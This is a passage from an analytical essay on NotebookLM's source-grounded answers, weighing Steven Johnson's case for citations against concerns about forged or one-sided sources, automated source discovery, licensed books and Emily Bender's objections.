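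Some of the looseness is deliberate. Google instructs the model to make the material interesting and to use helpful metaphors, and an invented metaphor has no source passage to cite. But a transcript could carry the same citation markers as a written answer, because according to Johnson the software drafts a script, fills in the details and revises it before adding the hesitations and overlaps of real speech. The transcript would be of limited use to people who listen while driving or walking, as Johnson likes to do.

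### Reading with the tool or instead of it

Albrecht-Crane also has a worry that better citations wouldn't remove. Summarising a text is partly an exercise in thinking about it, so a student who gets a summary from a machine misses that exercise, even if the summary is perfect. Researchers call this cognitive offloading. She cites work that links frequent use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking, especially among younger people, though that link doesn't establish which causes which.

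In *Machine Readable*, a newsletter post from June 2025, Johnson agrees with the journalist Ezra Klein that hours spent with a book change the reader in a way a summary can't. He writes that it would be "a step backwards" if people mainly used NotebookLM to replace their core sources. He says the tool reads "with me", and that its citations keep the original "one click away". He thinks a quick answer is all most people want from a car manual.

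Johnson's own example is early research for a possible book on the California Gold Rush. He gave NotebookLM passages from a modern history and an 1851 militiaman's account, both of which he had read in full, and added two sources on the Native people of the Yosemite Valley. He then asked what the two new sources contained that the others lacked. One answer led him to Maria Lebrado, a chief's granddaughter whom the militia had expelled from the valley and who returned near the end of her life. Johnson thought she might make a central character and kept her in mind as he read on. He compares the tool's contribution to jacket copy written for one reader, because it helps him decide what is worth reading.

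This is a convincing account of how an experienced author can use the tool, but it depends on Johnson already knowing half of the material, wanting to read the rest, and being able to tell a promising character from a dull one. A student with an essay due in the morning has none of these advantages. Johnson granted on The Vergecast that the tool will also help people who want only the illusion of understanding. He expects most of them to get caught eventually at work, but thinks school is trickier because it can reward bluffing. His answer for school was that NotebookLM constantly steers users back to the original text. People seldom check citations on other systems, which suggests that many students will not go back to the text.

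More recently Johnson has argued that the debate should also cover what people gain, which he calls "cognitive uploading", according to the 2026 notes to his interview on the podcast Future Around & Find Out. A commenter on his newsletter post about the idea had set up a "learning mode" with the chatbot Claude, in which it sometimes asks what a passage means instead of summarising it. The commenter found the questions annoying but planned to keep using the mode. This approach requires some reading before the answer arrives, whereas reading a cited source is optional and comes afterwards.

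## Whether the chosen sources deserve trust, and what the 2022 question still asks

Suppose someone forges a biography of Antoine De Machelet, the Belgian chemist Johnson made up to test GPT-3, and a student uploads it in good faith. When the student asks where De Machelet came from, the model answers that he was born in Ghent in 1798 and cites the first page, which gives that place and date. The model relied on the page, the page supports the claim, and the student opens the citation and confirms it. Johnson's first two premises hold, but the answer is as false as GPT-3's was, and more convincing because GPT-3 had no page to cite.

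An answer is faithful if it matches its source and true if it matches the world. Giving a model documents and having it cite them helps only with faithfulness. Whether a faithful answer is also true depends on the third premise, that users can choose trustworthy documents.

Adding a good source wouldn't necessarily expose the forgery. The best evidence against De Machelet is that a reliable dictionary of Belgian scientists has no entry for him, but a search for passages about him can't retrieve a missing entry, so it would return only pages of the forged biography. A model with the whole dictionary in its context window could notice that he is missing, though the student would probably have to ask whether the other sources mention him.

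### A militiaman's account of Yosemite

One-sided sources are a much more common problem than forgeries, and Johnson's Gold Rush notebook contained one, a militiaman's account by Lafayette Bunnell called *Discovery of the Yosemite*. Bunnell belonged to the Mariposa Battalion, which rode into the Yosemite Valley in 1851 looking for Native leaders involved in raids on American settlements. The heading of his first chapter includes the phrase "Major Savage and Savages", a pun on the name of the battalion's commander.

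A model could summarise Bunnell's book flawlessly, with a citation for every sentence, and still give only one side's account of a war. If Bunnell is its only source, the best it can do is keep attributing his claims to him. Without those attributions, the summary would present his opinions as the history of the valley.

Johnson did add two other texts, taken from public-domain websites, "to bring in the Indigenous perspective", according to *A.I. Is Poised to Rewrite History. Literally* (Wasik, 2025), the New York Times Magazine article that Johnson quotes in his newsletter. In the answer that led Johnson to Maria Lebrado, the model wrote that one of these texts, *The Ahwahneechees*, "helps to humanize the people beyond being a tribal mass". Adding them helped, because a model working from Bunnell alone would have had no other account to compare with his.

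But outsiders wrote both texts. Clark, who wrote *Indians of the Yosemite Valley and Vicinity* (1904), was one of the valley's first full-time white residents. According to a note with the online edition, he had no training in ethnography, and the Yosemite Miwok were extremely reluctant to discuss their mythology and culture, even with him. In *The Ahwahneechees* (1966), Bingaman admits that his opening legends come "filtered through the imagination of the white folk". He had some direct acquaintance with the community, and in *Guardians of the Yosemite* (1961) he dates his first visit to the Yosemite Indian Village to 1918, 67 years after the battalion arrived.

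Bingaman describes miners cutting down the acorn trees that Native people depended on, hunting their game and taking young women "willing or not", and he presents the raids as a response to the loss of food and territory. A few paragraphs later he writes that the settlers "took prompt action to protect themselves" and calls the Yosemites "treacherous", so a model could accurately cite his book for either account.

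His account also isn't independent of the battalion's. He describes the men around their campfire discussing what to name the valley, and credits Bunnell with the suggestion. Almost everyone who could have witnessed that scene was in the battalion. Wasik's article says 72 people, including Lebrado, were forced out of the valley, and Bingaman gives the same number for the group the battalion met on the trail, so even this detail of her life probably came from a militia headcount.

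Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose two accounts each have a one in ten chance of getting a detail wrong. If they were written independently, the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred. If one was copied from the other, the chance is still one in ten, even though the answer cites two sources.

Johnson was only looking for a book idea, and he wrote that he didn't yet trust the models to judge the merits of an approach independently. Still, the passage he quotes from Wasik gives the writers' names for the two books he had already read but only the titles of the two he added. A reader would have to spend a minute looking up who wrote those two to learn whose perspective they offered.

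### From choosing sources to approving them

Johnson's third premise was most plausible when users brought documents they already knew, as he did with almost twenty years of his own notes. By June 2025 Google had made this less necessary by adding Discover Sources, a feature that finds material on a topic. Johnson suggested using it to add a dozen sources to a draft, asking for ten surprising connections, and then going back to read the new sources.

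Other people can also choose the sources. TWiT's *The Future of AI-Powered Research*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of an interview with Johnson, describes "featured notebooks" in which experts select the sources. It adds that users created 140,000 public notebooks in the first month of sharing. Someone who opens one of these notebooks relies on its creator's choice of sources, much as a student relies on a teacher's reading list.

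The June 2026 upgrade went further. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026) explain in *Do better research with NotebookLM* that the tool used to work best for people who brought their own sources and knew their project well. Now a user can start with a loose question, and the tool helps build the library in the chat, using Google Search to find "relevant, high quality sources". They assure users that "You're still in control of the sources". Sood (2026) also stresses in *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade* that users choose what to include, and prints a Google screenshot in which the tool imports eleven sources.

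The user does have this control, but approving eleven suggested documents is different from choosing eleven documents oneself. Johnson could vouch for his own notes because he had written them. Someone who starts with only a question is often new to the subject and poorly equipped to judge the suggestions. In practice, they again rely heavily on Google's search ranking and the model.

Google's evidence that the suggestions are good is limited. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat report that the upgraded tool beat its predecessor in 78.2% of comparisons on web research and source discovery, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a large improvement, but they define the category as the ability to discover, retrieve and synthesise web sources, and don't mention checking whether those sources are accurate.

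The web may also be getting worse as a place to find sources. Martin Potthast, a computer scientist at the University of Kassel, accepts that retrieved documents reduce hallucination. But in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, Potthast (2026) warns that retrieval systems will increasingly find text generated by other models, and that language models favour such text over authentic documents during retrieval. If that holds for source discovery, the false biography of De Machelet could end up among the sources without a forger, just because someone had posted GPT-3's essay on a web page.

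Some sources can now enter a notebook without anyone approving them individually. Google's *Automatically add sources to your Gemini Notebooks in Workspace Studio* (2026) describes a workflow step, available from August, that adds text, files, web pages or videos to a notebook to keep it up to date. This seems fine for a team's own meeting notes, because the team chose where the documents come from even if nobody read each one. That choice is a much weaker guarantee when the documents come from the open web.

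So the original argument holds only in part. An answer with a visible list of sources that the user can open and delete is still better than one with no sources. But the user's choice of documents was supposed to provide a reason to believe them, and clicking to accept a suggested source doesn't provide that reason.

### Expert Intelligence and the case for paid knowledge

With the name change in July, Woodward announced that notebooks already worked inside the Gemini app and would soon reach AI Mode in Google Search. Expert Intelligence, the programme for adding purchased books to notebooks, followed in August. Cader (2026) described it to the book trade as a licensed platform in *Google Launches Licensed Version of Applying AI to Individual eBooks*.

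Johnson presents the programme as the completion of his original idea. To be a guide to human knowledge and not an oracle, the tool needs access to the best of that knowledge, much of which is behind paywalls. Google's research agents couldn't retrieve a subscription article even for a paying subscriber. He calls this missing material "intellectual dark matter".

Johnson, for example, had made a public notebook from about 30,000 words of his online articles on innovation. He had another quarter of a million words in three of his books, which editors and fact-checkers had gone over, but he couldn't add them without giving them away. Under the new arrangement, readers can add books they have bought, and Google has worked out rules with authors and publishers on training, sharing, attribution and payment.

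This is a good argument, and it partly answers the concern about software choosing the sources. Readers deliberately choose which books to buy, and a book usually has a named author and a publisher with a reputation to protect. A discovery tool limited to free web pages would miss much of the best work on most subjects.

A price is a poor test of truth, though. Johnson describes paywalled knowledge as so useful that people will pay for it, and thinks advice books are especially suited to reinvention, but people also pay for bad advice. In one use that Johnson and Houghteling propose, a woman uploads her journal alongside *The New Menopause* and asks how the author's expertise applies to her. The citations could show what the book recommends but not whether it suits her, because the author has never read the journal. The model has to apply the book to her journal itself, and that is the part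 of the answer she most needs to be right.

Google also has a commercial interest in which books people use. Readers must own the book through Google Play Books, and Google prompts people who share a notebook to buy their own copies. Johnson and Houghteling hope that the programme will "create content discovery" for authors, but they don't describe the tool recommending particular books to buy. If it starts to, Google will recommend the source, sell it and generate the answer from it, and users will need to know why it suggested one book over another. Johnson also has an interest, as a Google employee and an author.

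### Bender's objection to cited answers

Emily Bender told readers in the title of her reply to the 2022 feature to "Resist the Urge to be Impressed". Her *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024) gives three reasons why retrieval doesn't fix chatbots: the summary may still add or omit things, its presence discourages people from reading the documents, and the format implies that every question has an answer the computer can supply. In a talk that same month, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024), she compared the output to papier-mâché, which is still papier-mâché however good the documents used to make it.

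Her claim that a correct answer is correct only "by chance" is too strong, because chance wouldn't explain how Gemini found and quoted the right suitcase in Johnson's unpublished manuscript. She also argues that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one right 50% of the time, because people will trust it more and check it less. In a hundred answers, the better system makes 5 errors and the worse one 50. Even if readers caught none of the 5, they would have to catch more than 45 of the 50 for the worse system to mislead them less often. That could happen if people stopped relying on the worse system altogether, but it is a lot to expect.

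The best part of Bender's case is her argument that even a searchbot that was always correct would be a bad way to get information, because it would keep people from making sense of their sources. Her example is a medical question, where a single synthesised answer would replace search results that might include a university medical centre, WebMD, Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. By comparing those results, a person learns which to rely on, and may find other patients to talk to.

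This objection hardly applies to Johnson's Gold Rush research. He asked how his sources differed, which is one of the activities Bender wants to protect, and he found new reading through his tool. In an earlier talk, *Risks of using "generative AI" for information access* (2024), she called search engines that connect people with sources "incredibly useful", so she and Johnson agree more on this point than they seem to. Her objection applies much more to a beginner who types a question, accepts eleven suggested sources and reads the summary without finding out where each source comes from.

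### The worries of 2022, one by one

Grounding does most for the worry about fabrication, though it offers no protection against an invention already in the document.

With source grounding, the worry about biased training data becomes partly a worry about which sources the user chooses. Good medical guidelines give the model better material than the average web page, but if someone uploads a quack's pamphlet, the model may faithfully summarize its false claims. People can also upload only sources they agree with, and the citations will then make their existing view look well supported. The model still interprets every source with weights trained on the web text that Whittaker complained about.

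Grounding responds to the opacity of language models by replacing the question of why a model made a claim with the easier question of what supports it. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat promise "better visibility into the thinking process", which may help users follow the steps of a task but doesn't establish that the displayed steps caused the answer.

Grounding has an underrated advantage in handling values. With PALMS, OpenAI picked one set of texts for everybody, whereas grounding lets people who disagree about why American prisons hold so many Black and brown men each supply their own sources. One person can also supply sources from both sides and ask where they conflict.

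The model's own values still affect its answers. Its praise for *The Ahwahneechees* for humanising people whom other books treated as a mass was a moral judgement about the sources. Most readers today would agree with that judgement, just as Johnson at first agreed with the PALMS answer about prisons. But a user can't tell from the chosen documents or a citation which judgements of this kind the model will make.

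Grounding does almost nothing to settle the question of who decides. Users choose what goes into a notebook, but Google decides which model reads it, how the tool finds sources and what terms apply. In the 2022 feature, Johnson had cited Google and Facebook as examples of how dominance in a new technology can bring astonishing power over society. In her 2024 post, Bender made a related complaint about search, that society has handed access to information to commercial interests when it should support that access as a public good.

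Expert Intelligence does give publishers more say. Johnson describes about a year of talks with authors, publishers and educators, and publishers can bargain because they can withhold their books. Ordinary users have no comparable leverage, and neither do people who never use the tool but are affected by decisions based on its answers. Whittaker asked why anybody needed to build these models at all, and a method for using a finished model can't answer that question.
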